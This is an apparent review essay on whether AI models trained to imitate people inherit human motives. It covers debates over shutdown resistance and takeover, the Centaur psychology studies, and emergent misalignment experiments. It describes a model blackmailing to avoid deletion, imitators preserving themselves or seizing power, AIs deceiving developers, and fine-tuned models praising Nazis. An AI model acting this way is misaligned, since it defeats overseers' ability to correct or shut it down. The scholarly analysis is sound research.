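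Suppose a user tells an email assistant that its operator will delete it on Friday. People who write about a threat to their own lives usually want to escape it. If the model imitates them and treats deletion as a threat to its own life, it has a reason to prevent the deletion. The blackmail tests on an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used this kind of scenario, though that model was not trained only to imitate human writing.

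Bengio and colleagues also doubt that imitation would keep a model's abilities at a human level. The model learns from almost everyone who has written anything, and it can work faster than people, use search algorithms and exchange information among millions of copies. If the "self" it tries to preserve is a set of goals, it can survive by copying itself, which no person can do. So the model might work out how to take over the world even if no writer in its training data knew how.

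Faithful imitation also reproduces people's errors and lies. Asking the model to make only true statements doesn't solve this, because people sometimes lie or make mistakes even when they get the same request. Bengio and colleagues would rather build a system that treats what people write as evidence about what is true, and that estimates probabilities instead of pursuing goals.

The best reply to the inherited-goals objection is that a faithful copy would also inherit what restrains those goals. In Davidson's account, people weigh many considerations, and most people who want money or a long life also care about others. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, points out that people generally resist death and brainwashing but are not trying to kill everyone else. An imitator that gave survival, and the considerations that normally outweigh it,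 the same weight people do would be about as dangerous as a person.

But people may hold back partly because they lack power, as one reader of Cohen and Hutter's argument objected. Bengio and colleagues argue that peace between two parties is stable if each can destroy the other, as with two nuclear-armed states, but may not last if one finds a way to win with high certainty. So the reply is convincing for an imitator with roughly human power, but less convincing for one that no longer has to fear anybody.

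### Stacking blocks

*Against mimicry*, an essay by Christiano on the website Arbital, is about a "copycat", an AI that predicts what its user would do and then does it. Christiano thinks the proposal is more sensible than it first appears. A user can't be in an AI's situation, but could operate the AI by remote control to show it what to do. If the user is bad at a task that a robot could do well, another AI can help the user, and the copycat can learn from the two together. Prediction also doesn't have to be a roundabout way of solving problems, because a copycat can use a planning algorithm to predict someone's plan.

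Christiano also expects little trouble when the user has information that the copycat lacks, because the copycat can predict the user's behaviour from its own sensor data. This seems too optimistic. The lender's imitator predicted the lender's decisions from what it could observe, without the register of debts, and it refused applicants at random and was prone to self-delusion.

For Christiano, the main attraction of the copycat is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". It would not plot to take over the world unless its user would do the same in its position. But this assumes that the copycat can do what the user does, and he thinks most realistic systems won't be able to match a person exactly in any complex domain.

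In his example, a person shows a robot how to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise the pile collapses. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. Suppose the robot fails in a fraction $q$ of its trials and stacks slowly in the rest. Failing is the only behavior they share, so the chance that they do the same thing in a given trial is $0.05q$, which is highest when the robot always fails.

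Other measures of similarity lead to the same result. One that Christiano mentions is the KL divergence, which is infinite if the robot ever does something the person never does. Another is the squared Hellinger distance, which appears in the guarantee for next-token prediction. For three robots, the values work out as follows:

| Robot | Chance of matching the person | KL divergence | Squared Hellinger distance |
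|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 5% | 3.0 | 0.78 |
| Fails 5% of the time, otherwise stacks slowly | 0.25% | infinite | 0.95 |
| Always stacks slowly | 0% | infinite | 1 |

The robot that always fails is tied for the hardest to tell apart from the person, not the single hardest, as Christiano says. If a trial is equally likely to come from the person or the robot, an ideal judge will misidentify its source 2.5% of the time for any robot that fails in at least 5% of its trials.

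People would want the robot in the bottom row, which stacks the blocks slowly every time. Christiano concludes that training an algorithm to imitate its user doesn't guarantee that it will do only what the user would do, and that users should not want such a guarantee anyway. The person might fail once, but would almost never fail a hundred times in a row, as the best mimic does. An imitator that was limited to the person's own actions, like the one that Cohen and colleagues designed to ask for help, could never stack the blocks slowly, because the person never does.

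The robot goes wrong because it copies the person's actions without the reason for them, which is to get the blocks stacked. A robot that had taken over this reason would stack the blocks as fast as it could, though it is slow. It would have no reason to knock them over just because the person sometimes does.

Christiano proposes falling back on maximisation. The system could infer what outcome the person wants and pursue it, or choose the actions that a human rater scores as the best reproduction of the intended behaviour. He considers this sensible but thinks direct imitation is still worth trying to fix, because maximisation may cause its own problems.

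A defender of imitation could instead choose a measure of similarity that treats slow stacking as a small error and a collapse as a serious one. This would work for the blocks, but choosing the measure requires knowing which differences matter to the person, and that again requires knowing the reason. The defender could also say the problem will shrink as imitators improve, since Cohen and Hutter's safety argument is about advanced imitators. That may be true, but a machine can surpass people in many respects and still fall short of them in others.

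### The actress

If the argument from hidden states is right, a good enough predictor will work out what a writer believes and wants. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, agrees that prediction requires modelling the writer's thoughts, but he does not expect the model to think like the writer. Predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. A person can write "3,233, 53, 61" by multiplying 53 by 61, but a model has to factor 3,233 to predict the last two numbers from the first. No current model can do this with large enough primes, but training would still reward one that could.

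Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to human mistakes. Someone who knows you well enough to predict your errors could play you on stage, errors included, without being as error-prone as you are. He also points out that people can predict how flint will chip without behaving like flint. Because predicting all human text is a different and harder task than being human, he would be surprised if models ended up thinking the way people do.

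Readers who reviewed the post accepted that training keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability, but several disputed that this leads the model to think in inhuman ways. One argued that whether models think differently depends on whether their task is different, not on whether it is harder. A different task may not require different thinking either. For example, if a pupil always forgets to carry the one, the easiest way to predict the pupil's answers is to do the sums as the pupil does, without carrying.

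In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI built with current methods would kill everyone. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, from the book's online supplement, extends the argument to feelings and motives. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a bar as an individual. Predicting them doesn't make her drunk. If it did, she might confuse a drunk Alice with a drunk Carol, and her predictions would get worse. Anyone adjusting her brain to improve her predictions would therefore avoid adjustments that made her drunk.

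People do sometimes predict anger by letting themselves feel a little angry. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works because human brains are alike, so one person's brain can serve as a model of another's. A language model begins training with nothing in common with the people it has to predict, so they expect it to find some other way to predict both good and bad behaviour. A model trained only on kind things that people have written might move its users to tears, but they say the kindness "wouldn't be real".

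The example of drunkenness makes the case look stronger than it is. Alcohol impairs the thinking that prediction depends on, so training would tend to select against anything like it. There is no comparable pressure against wanting to help someone, because that motive doesn't impair prediction in the same way. The emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 give each side some support. They track the emotions of whichever character matters to the text, as an actress might, but they also influence the model's own choices.

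Yudkowsky and Soares's argument also requires the model to have dangerous motives of its own, and a lack of human motives doesn't establish that. The actress has motives apart from her role, but a pure predictor may have nothing behind its performance except predicting. Cohen and Hutter rebut six arguments that an imitator would acquire goals of its own. Yudkowsky and Soares base their case for strange goals mainly on the further training companies give their models, which goes beyond imitation.

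### Honesty and schmonesty

Carlsmith disputes that alien motives would lead to disaster. As he reconstructs it, the book's main argument is that training leaves an AI with a tangle of strange drives, at least one of which is open-ended, so the AI can always satisfy it a little better with more matter and energy. On this argument, a powerful enough AI will take control of those resources and create a world that has no value for people.

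Carlsmith uses "human-like" to mean built from human concepts, not sharing human motives. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips would count as human-like if it understood paperclips as people do. He isn't sure that AIs will be alien in this sense. Natural selection couldn't make our ancestors care directly about spreading their genes, because they had no concept of genetic fitness. Pretraining, by contrast, gives a model concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early on. Carlsmith grants that a model can understand honesty without caring about it, but thinks honesty is more likely to shape what the model wants if the model already has the concept.

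His main reply doesn't depend on this, since he goes on to suppose that the motives are alien. He agrees that an AI that optimised the whole future would need exactly the right values, because extreme optimisation would magnify any error. But he doesn't want anyone to build one. He wants AIs that follow instructions and reject opportunities to seize power. For these AIs, how they judge actions matters more than which outcomes they prefer. Someone with a rule against lying, for example, may refuse to lie now even if refusing will lead them to tell five lies later.

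Carlsmith thinks that motives of this kind can tolerate more error. Image classifiers can be reliable enough on new pictures even though they don't recognise cats the way people do and can be fooled by altered pictures that would not fool a person. He imagines two AIs, one that cares about honesty and one that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour in training. If honesty keeps the first AI from seizing power, schmonesty may do the same for the second, as long as the two concepts agree in the situations the second AI meets. Similarly, two people can both be trustworthy even if they disagree about whether a bizarre hypothetical counts as lying.

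Schmonesty is a correlate of honesty, just as the form in the lender's files was a correlate of debt. Carlsmith argues that a correlate may be good enough if the correlation holds wherever a failure would be catastrophic.

The correlate is less reliable if the AI is searching for a way around it. Suppose one lie in 10,000 counts as schmonest. An AI that encountered random opportunities to lie would rarely find an exception. But if it considered a million dishonest plans to reach a goal, about 100 would count as schmonest. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem, which the AI safety literature calls the "nearest unblocked neighbor". He notes that it would affect even an AI with perfectly human concepts, because a strong enough search can also find harmful plans that involve no lies. An AI that gives the rule too much weight becomes too cautious about breaking it, which makes it less useful.

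Yudkowsky and Soares argue, in a passage that Carlsmith quotes, that a superintelligent AI would constantly face situations radically unlike those in its training because it would have more options. Carlsmith replies that this is plausible but not inevitable, since developers could increase an AI's abilities while it had no opportunity to go rogue, then train and test it at its new level before giving it more freedom. He also argues that anyone who takes Sydney's behaviour as a sign that alignment is hard should take the many uneventful conversations with chatbots as a sign that it is easier.

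He concedes that current AIs plausibly already have alien motives, and that such motives make behaviour in new situations harder to predict. He is very worried that an AI might behave well only to deceive its developers, and sees alien motives as one possible cause. He is most hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, whose options people can still restrict and which could help with alignment research. He thinks it would be "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange drives to turn down power, and he wants alignment research to find an alternative.

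This is only limited support for imitation as a route to safe AI. Carlsmith has in mind AIs trained to follow instructions. A pure imitator has learned to do what people do, and people don't always follow instructions, least of all an instruction to let someone shut them down for good.

### Opposite assumptions

The objection raised by Russell and by Bengio and colleagues assumes that a model takes over human reasons, while Yudkowsky and Soares assume that it doesn't. Christiano's example also assumes that the robot lacks the person's reason, because a robot that wanted the blocks stacked wouldn't choose to fail. If researchers found that a model resisted shutdown because it wanted to survive, and that it gave survival the same weight against other considerations as people do, this would support Russell and count against Yudkowsky and Soares. Evidence that the model's choices depended on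 something no human cares about would do the reverse.

A critic could still argue that imitation is dangerous either way, but can't add the two risks together. Suppose the critic puts the chance of disaster at 40% if a model takes over human motives and 40% if it doesn't. The overall chance is then 40%, not 80%, and learning which case is true wouldn't change it. To defend that figure, the critic would have to show both that human motives become dangerous in something more powerful than a person and that alien motives lead to catastrophe in the situations the model will meet.

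Both objections could apply to the same model if they concerned different motives. A model might acquire the wish to survive, which people express in all kinds of writing, but learn only the phrases that go with affection. It would then have a human reason to resist shutdown but lack the affection that gives people a reason not to hurt anyone in the process. Showing this would require separate evidence about each motive.

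## Whether imitators of human choices hold up when the situation changes

If a model has learned something that merely accompanied people's decisions, the mistake shows only when that thing and the real cause no longer occur together. Psychologists separate the two on purpose in experiments by changing one part of a person's situation, keeping the rest the same, and recording what the person does. A model that has learned why people choose as they do should still predict their choices well after the change.

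### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this kind in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They compiled Psych-101, a collection of records from 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 participants made 10,681,650 choices. They wrote out each participant's session as text, with the instructions followed by what the participant saw, chose and received. They then fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 to predict the choices, and named the result Centaur.

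The loss was computed only on the tokens that recorded a person's choice, so this was behavioural cloning of human decisions. In many of the Psych-101 experiments, the experimenters decided what each option would pay, so the payments did not depend on the participant's habits or mood. Psych-101 therefore contains many of the interventions that the driver's recordings lacked, and an imitator trained on it has a better chance of finding the causes of people's choices than one trained on ordinary writing.

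Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with Llama before fine-tuning and with cognitive models, which are small mathematical models that psychologists design for one kind of task. Each successive test differed more from the training data. The figures are average losses per choice, so lower is better.

| What was new | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
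| Cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Task structure | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Domain (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

For new participants in familiar experiments, Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the cognitive models. It predicted choices better than the cognitive models in all but one experiment.

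The new cover story was for a game called the two-step task. In Psych-101's version, participants choose between spaceships that look for treasure on distant planets. In the new version, they choose between magic carpets, which no experiment in Psych-101 uses. This changes the words that accompanied people's choices but not the logic of the game. Centaur's advantage over Llama was almost as large as before, so it can't have depended on the spaceships.

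To test a new structure, Binz and colleagues used a game that adds a third option to a two-option task. Centaur did very well, but comparing it with the cognitive model makes it look better than it should. The cognitive model's settings came from a similar two-option game and did not suit the new one, so it scored 0.98, only slightly better than the 1.10 from guessing evenly among three options. Llama is the better comparison here. Psych-101 also includes games with more than three options, so the change was fairly mild.

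The last row is the hardest test, because Binz and colleagues had kept every study of logical reasoning out of the training data. Centaur typically gave people's answers a probability of about 19%, compared with 15% for Llama. They also tested the models on six other kinds of experiment missing from Psych-101, including moral dilemmas and economic games. Centaur predicted people's choices better than Llama did in five of them. In the sixth, a long sequence of linked decisions, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

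### Predicting the next choice and playing alone

In all these tests, Centaur saw the person's actual choices so far before it predicted the next one. This helps an imitator that only copies the previous choice, because the person's choices keep correcting it. If it played alone, it would never switch. De Haan and colleagues similarly found that, in Pong, the imitator with the lower error on recordings played worse.

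Binz and colleagues therefore also let Centaur play three games by itself, with its own choices fed back to it. In one, which tests how people explore two options of unknown value, it earned 54.12 points on average and people earned 52.78. It also explored the option whose value was more uncertain to a similar degree as people did, which a rule of repeating the previous choice would never do.

The two-step task is more informative about reasons, because psychologists designed it to distinguish two ways of choosing. Participants choose between two spaceships, and each usually flies to its own planet but occasionally flies to the other one. Suppose a participant takes the first spaceship, it makes a rare trip to the second spaceship's usual planet, and the participant finds treasure there. Two people who have this same experience and both want more treasure can choose for different reasons.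 One who repeats whatever choice led to treasure will take the first spaceship again, while one who plans ahead will take the second, because it usually flies to the planet where the treasure was.

When Centaur played this game, some of its runs followed the first pattern, some followed the second, and others mixed the two. The distribution had two peaks, as it does for people. This is the best evidence in the paper that Centaur learned something like the considerations people act on, since copying an average participant would have produced one peak. However, this game and the other two that Centaur played alone were in its training data. In the main tests on unfamiliar tasks, it always had a real person's choices to follow.

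Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, also question what success on the two-step task can establish. They described the task to other language models without training them on it, and some of these models fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. Models without such training also matched human brain scans to a similar degree, which weakens Binz and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning brought Centaur's internal activity closer to brain activity. Da Pelo and colleagues warn against the "ascription fallacy", which is inferring that a system works as people do because it produces what people produce.

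The warning is sound, but the result doesn't favour either side as clearly as they suggest. The other models were trained on a vast amount of human writing, so they may have learned both ways of choosing before they were given the task. If so, training Centaur on ten million human choices added little on this task because it had already learned both in pretraining. Still, a good fit on the two-step task can't be taken as a sign that training on human choices gave Centaur something the other models lack.

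### Centaur without the instructions

The task is usually a participant's main reason for pressing one key rather than another. If Centaur can predict the key presses without knowing the task, it must be using something else. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, removed crucial information from the instructions. According to Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Centaur still did much better than the cognitive models.

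Liu and Ding suspected that Centaur could have worked out the task from the text that remained, so they took the four tasks on which it had fitted people's choices best and changed the text in three ways. In the first condition, they deleted the instructions and kept the record of what the participant saw and did. In the second, they replaced the instructions with an order to output "J" at every choice, whatever came before or after. In the third, they deleted everything except the choices, leaving a string of letters.

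Liu and Ding reasoned that a model that understood the task would drop to chance without the instructions, and that a model that followed instructions would answer "J" every time when told to. Centaur did neither. With the instructions missing or replaced, it still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks and Llama on two. With only the choice letters left, it beat the cognitive models on two. They conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

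Two of the conditions don't support this conclusion well. One task was about planting trees in two gardens. With the instructions deleted, the text still described each tree, gave the participant's choice, and stated how many points planting the tree earned or would have earned. A person could work out the game from a few such lines.

The condition with the order to output "J" has a different problem. It tests obedience, but Centaur was trained to predict what participants do, and the rest of the text showed a participant who was ignoring the order. Suppose a predictor initially assigns a 99% probability to this person being obedient. If an obedient person presses another key once in a thousand trials and a disobedient one does so half the time, a single press of another key lowers that probability to about 17%, and a second press lowers it to almost zero. A good imitator of this participant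 should therefore ignore the order too.

The result with bare letters is harder to explain away, because they contain no trees, gardens or points. They show only the order of the choices, including any tendency to repeat or alternate. Such habits can predict choices well. If people repeated their previous choice 85% of the time, a model based only on this habit would have a loss of 0.42, lower than the cognitive models' average of 0.56 across Psych-101. So at least on two tasks, Centaur can outperform the cognitive models without information about what people were choosing between.

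That still doesn't establish what Centaur uses when it has the whole text, since it may then rely on different cues. Liu and Ding report that Centaur did significantly better on every task with the original text than in any of their altered conditions, so it was using some of what they had removed. They acknowledge that the original text may have helped partly because it resembled Centaur's training data.

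Binz and colleagues' own analysis also suggests that earlier choices matter. For two experiments, one on gambles and one on choosing between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, they estimated how well any model could predict answers from the question alone. Centaur beat this limit, which was possible because it also saw the person's other answers. When it had to predict each answer without seeing the others, it only matched the cognitive models. Much of its lead in these experiments therefore came from learning about the individual participant. It could have learned partly about the person's reasons, such as how patient they are, and partly about their habits, but the overall score doesn't separate the two.

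Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, ran a fuller set of deletions on material far from Centaur's training. They used nine earlier studies in which people read computer code and answered questions, such as what a program would output. Centaur's average loss was 1.63, compared with 1.85 for Llama, and Centaur was significantly better on seven of the nine studies. The researchers then removed the task description, the code, and the participant's earlier trials and answers, separately and in every combination.

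With the full text, Centaur's lead over Llama had an effect size of 0.17, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual values. Removing either the code or the task description reduced the lead to 0.13, while removing the earlier trials and answers increased it to 0.43. So Llama relied more than Centaur on a person's previous answers, and Centaur made more use of the task itself. This is the opposite of what one would expect if fine-tuning had mainly taught Centaur to follow patterns in the answers.

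Some of that growth may come from the answer format. Centaur's lead also grew sharply when Lehmen and colleagues removed everything, and they suggest that Centaur had learned the one-character answer format from Psych-101. Llama has to pick up the format from earlier answers, so deleting those would hurt Llama more even if Centaur couldn't interpret code at all. The format can't explain why Centaur gained more from the code and the description, but those differences are small.

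Three studies of "atoms of confusion", short pieces of code that reliably mislead human readers, were exceptions. In all three, Llama made better use of the code than Centaur did. Llama predicted people slightly better overall in one of them, and the two models were about equal in another. Lehmen and colleagues suggest that these pieces of code engage mental processes that Psych-101 represents poorly. If they are right, Centaur's training carried over to new tasks better when people's answers had familiar causes than when the causes were new.

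### The same score by different means

Another way to look for people's reasons is to examine how they reach a result, since reaching the same score in a different way suggests different considerations. In *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) gave 30 short tasks to people and to three leading AI models of 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They kept data from 97 people and collected 50 runs from each model.

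On 13 of the tasks, the models' scores were statistically indistinguishable from people's. One was the kind of puzzle websites use to block bots, where the user clicks every picture that contains, say, a bus. People and models solved these puzzles equally well but clicked the pictures in different orders.

For each task, Rmus and colleagues also computed measures that psychologists already used to describe how people choose, such as how often someone repeats a choice that was just rewarded. They trained a classifier to distinguish people from models using these measures. Its AUC averaged 0.88 on the 13 matched tasks, which means it would pick out the human run from a pair of one human and one machine run 88% of the time. A classifier given only the scores reached 0.55, barely better than guessing.

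The models worked from screenshots and sent back commands that a script turned into clicks, so some of the differences may come from this setup rather than from how the models decide. Three of the four authors work for a company called Proof of Human, which has an interest in finding that people and machines can be told apart. But two of the four, Milena Rmus and Thomas Griffiths, helped create Centaur, so the team had no evident reason to make it look bad.

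Centaur takes only text as input, so Rmus and colleagues tested it on three tasks that are easy to write out. In the first, players choose among four decks of cards that differ in risk and reward. In the second, they have to discover a sorting rule that changes without warning. In the third, they pay to uncover tiles before making a judgment. In the following table, distance is the average effect size of the difference between people and the model across the process measures, and zero is a perfect match. The last column is the share of runs that a classifier labeled as human.

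| System | Distance from people | Taken for human |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.65 | at most 20% |
| GPT-5 | 1.36 | at most 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.07 | at most 20% |
| Centaur | 0.44 | 44% |
| Models trained on human actions, same task | 0.40 | 42% |
| Models trained on process measures too, same task | 0.22 | 66% |
| Models trained on human actions, another task | 0.62 | 17% |
| Models trained on process measures too, another task | 0.66 | 20% |

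Centaur, playing alone here, came much closer to people than the general-purpose models did. So, at least on these three tasks, training on human choices brings a model closer to how people approach them.

The lower half of the table is more revealing. Rmus and colleagues fine-tuned five open models with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. For some versions, they used only the usual loss on people's actions, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$. For others, they added a penalty for missing the human averages:

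$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \sum_k w_k \left(\frac{f_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2$$

Here $f_k$ is the model's value on process measure $k$, $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the average and the spread among people, and $\lambda$ and the $w_k$ set how much each part counts. Suppose people repeat their previous choice of deck 40% of the time on average, with a spread of 10 points. A model that repeats it 60% of the time is two spreads above the human average, so its penalty on this measure is 4 before weighting.

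The penalty worked on the measures it covered. At best, the classifier labeled 90.5% of a model's runs as human. But when Rmus and colleagues trained the models on some measures and tested them on others from the same task, the average share labeled human fell to 39%, below Centaur's 43% on the same comparison. On a different task, the average fell to 20%, and the advantage over plain imitation of actions almost disappeared.

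People repeat rewarded choices because of how they weigh recent rewards. The penalty trained the models to repeat such choices at the right rate, which they could do without weighing rewards as people do. The process measures were good evidence of how a player decides until the models were trained to match them. Centaur's 0.44 is also limited evidence of how it decides, because a process measure summarises behaviour, and two players who decide for different reasons can have the same summary.

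### Causes that the text leaves out

Some differences between Centaur and people may arise because Centaur never receives what people respond to. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Even Wrong* that most participants did not read the experiments as text. Psych-101 includes a Go/No-Go test with 463 participants and about 150,000 trials. In such tests, participants press a key as fast as they can when they see one signal and hold back when they see another. They often fail to hold back because they press the key before they have finished deciding. The written version has no flashing signal and no time pressure, so Centaur can learn how often people slip, but its input contains nothing that causes the slips. The lender's imitator had the same problem when it could not see the register of debts.

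Orr and colleagues note that nobody has given the text version to people. This would be a simple and useful experiment. If people who read the trials without time pressure rarely made mistakes, while Centaur kept making them at the original rate, its errors would resemble human errors but have a different cause.

Their main objection is that Centaur doesn't propose any mechanism of the mind. A theory of memory, for instance, rules out memories that grow stronger the longer they go unused. A model like Centaur could learn that pattern as readily as the real one if it were in the training data. This is a serious fault in a scientific theory, but it matters less for an imitator, which only has to learn the reasons people have, even if it could have learned others.

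### Judging causes

Centaur's successes concern choices. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) examined judgments about what caused what, which people often rely on when they choose. It compared more than 20 language models, though not Centaur, with 48 students who had answered the same questions in an earlier study.

All the questions concern an effect with two independent causes. For example, a car may fail to start because of a flat battery or an empty tank. If the car doesn't start and you find that the battery is flat, an empty tank becomes less likely, because the battery already explains the failure. This is called explaining away. Dettki and colleagues describe each respondent with a small formula, which amounts to the following probability that the effect does not occur. In it, $C_1$ and $C_2$ are 1 if the cause is present and 0 if it is absent:

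$$P(\text{no effect}) = (1 - m_1 C_1)\,(1 - m_2 C_2)\,(1 - b)$$

The strengths of the two causes are $m_1$ and $m_2$, and $b$ is the probability that the effect occurs because of some unmentioned cause when neither is present. Suppose each cause is present half the time and has a strength of 0.8, and $b$ is 0.1. If the car fails to start, the probability of an empty tank is 89% when the battery is fine and 54% when it is flat. The explaining-away effect is the difference, 35 percentage points.

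It was worth only about 10 points for the students and much more for most of the language models. When the students knew nothing about the effect, they also wrongly let the presence of one cause change their estimate of the other, although the instructions had described the two as independent. Most of the models did not make this error. These models had learned from an enormous amount of human writing but did not judge causes the way the students did.

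The difference in explaining away may not be a human error. If $b$ and both strengths are 0.5, the correct figure drops to about 6 points, because something unmentioned could easily have stopped the car. The students' answers fitted higher values of $b$ than most models' answers did. The students apparently assumed that the question had left out some causes, while the models answered as if the stated causes were nearly the only ones. Dettki and colleagues acknowledge that they never specified in their prompts which assumption to make.

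When the models reasoned step by step, the best models' answers put the 11 questions in nearly the same order as the students' answers did, with a rank correlation of about 0.85. They still differed from the students on the two patterns that reveal how people think about causes, a difference that an overall measure of agreement would have hidden. Most of these models had also been trained further to give good answers, so the result is better evidence about finished assistants than about pure imitators. The later training may have removed the human errors.

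Dettki and colleagues also replaced the names of the causes with random strings and inserted irrelevant sentences. Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed its answers, while smaller and older models changed theirs considerably, and reasoning step by step made many of them more consistent. A model that has learned how causes work should give the same answers whatever the causes are called, so the better models' consistency is some evidence that they have learned this. But there are no human answers to the altered questions, and people might have changed their answers too.

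### Simulated experiments

Other researchers use language models to simulate the participants in experiments, and test whether the simulated people respond to a change as real people do. The most encouraging result is from *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024), which used GPT-4 to simulate the participants in 70 survey experiments in the United States. The correlation between the predicted effects and the actual ones was 0.85, and it was 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 had therefore learned a good deal about how people react when what they read changes. But a well-informed forecaster could make the same predictions without being moved by any of the messages, so the result doesn't establish that GPT-4 shares the reactions it predicts.

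Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found a problem when they simulated customers with a language model and varied a product's price in the prompt. In a real experiment, a random price carries no information about the shop or the customer. In the simulation, a high price may also change the model's assumptions about everything the prompt leaves open, as if the price had been observed rather than set by the experimenter. The simulated demand can then look implausible.

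An invented example illustrates the size of the error. Suppose 80% of customers in a town buy a drink at \$2 and 20% buy it at \$5, while 95% of airport customers buy it at \$2 and 70% at \$5. If nine in ten texts that mention the low price are set in town, and nine in ten that mention the high price are set at an airport, then raising the price in the prompt lowers the simulated share of buyers from about 82% to 65%. An experiment that randomly assigned the two prices to equal numbers of town and airport customers would find a fall from about 88% to 45%. The model can correctly predict how each kind of customer responds to price and still get the experiment wrong, because changing the price in the prompt also changes the mix of customers it simulates. Gui and Toubia argue that more training data can't fully solve this, since the prompt is ambiguous, and report promising results from telling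 the model how the experiment works.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tried changes of another kind in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. They reworded moral scenarios so that a small change in the text made a large difference to the meaning. The models' judgments, including Centaur's, then diverged from people's. This need not contradict Hewitt and colleagues. In most experiments, a big change in meaning comes with a big change in wording, so a model that responds to wording will usually respond correctly. Schröder and colleagues' scenarios removed that link between wording and meaning.

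Models can do better in new situations if they are told how people reason. For *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) wrote instructions based on theories of how people play strategic games, and used human data from a few games to select and combine them. Agents with these instructions predicted people's first moves in a large set of unfamiliar games better than standard game theory did, and better than the same model without the instructions. The model could evidently apply a human way of reasoning to a new game when given a description of that reasoning, but it did so less well by default, although such descriptions are common in the kind of text it learned from.

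### Reasons that no experiment varied

The most revealing test of Centaur would combine features that existing tests have only separately. People and Centaur would receive the same text for a game new to both, and Centaur would play alone. Halfway through, the experimenters would change one thing that matters to people and leave the wording almost the same. If Centaur changed its play when people did, and by as much, it would be hard to argue that it was following a habit or reacting to a turn of phrase.

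Even then, the result would cover only the reasons the experimenters had varied. Psychologists vary points and probabilities all the time, so a model can learn from their records that participants prefer more points to fewer. But one participant may want points because they pay money, another out of pride, and a third to please the person running the study. As with the two motives of Davidson's poisoner, a model can't learn which motive a participant has as long as all three press the same keys. The difference would matter if the experimenter asked participants to do something that made them lose points. A model trained on the records could only guess whether they would agree.

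## Whether training on human conduct passes on the reasons for it

Records of key presses leave out why people pressed the keys, but other training data can include the reason. Researchers can train models on the same conduct with different reasons given for it, then compare the models in situations that weren't in the training data. Models that learn only the conduct should behave the same way. Any difference caused by the change in reasons means the models learned something from them, though they may not have learned to act on them.

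### The same code for two purposes

Betley and colleagues reported the best-known result of this kind in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned chat models on examples in which the assistant answered programming requests with insecure code that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Their accuracy on the TruthfulQA questions fell to 47.4%. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

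The standard test is a set of eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" In later replications, researchers sampled 100 answers to each question, had another model score them from 0 to 100 for alignment, and counted any answer scoring below 50 as misaligned.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on data in which the user asked for insecure code for a teaching purpose. The assistant in this data still supplied insecure code, but they found no broad misbehaviour in the trained models.

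The argument from hidden states explains this well if the model infers what kind of author would have produced the examples and then behaves as that author would in other situations. Suppose that one author in a hundred is malicious, and that malicious authors put a vulnerability into 90% of their code while other authors put one into 5%. One insecure reply raises the probability that the author is malicious from 1% to 15%, a second raises it to 77%, and a third to 98%. But if the user asked for a vulnerability, and both kinds of author would supply one 90% of the time, the probability stays at 1%. The request explains away the insecure code, as in the example of the flat battery and the empty tank.

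In 2025, Betley and colleagues published further cases of what they called "weird generalization". They trained a model to use outdated names for birds, and it began to answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century. They trained another on harmless biographical details that fitted Adolf Hitler, and it took on his persona. No single example identified him, so the model had to infer an author who fitted them all. The bird result may have a simpler explanation, though. Old bird names appear in old books, which also describe the telegraph as new, so a network could connect the two without inferring anything about an author.

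### Inoculation prompting

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned the teaching-purpose result into a training method. They added an instruction to the training examples that accounted for the unwanted behaviour, and left it out when they used the model. In a simple demonstration, they trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." When they left out the instruction after training, the model answered in English, though still often in capitals.

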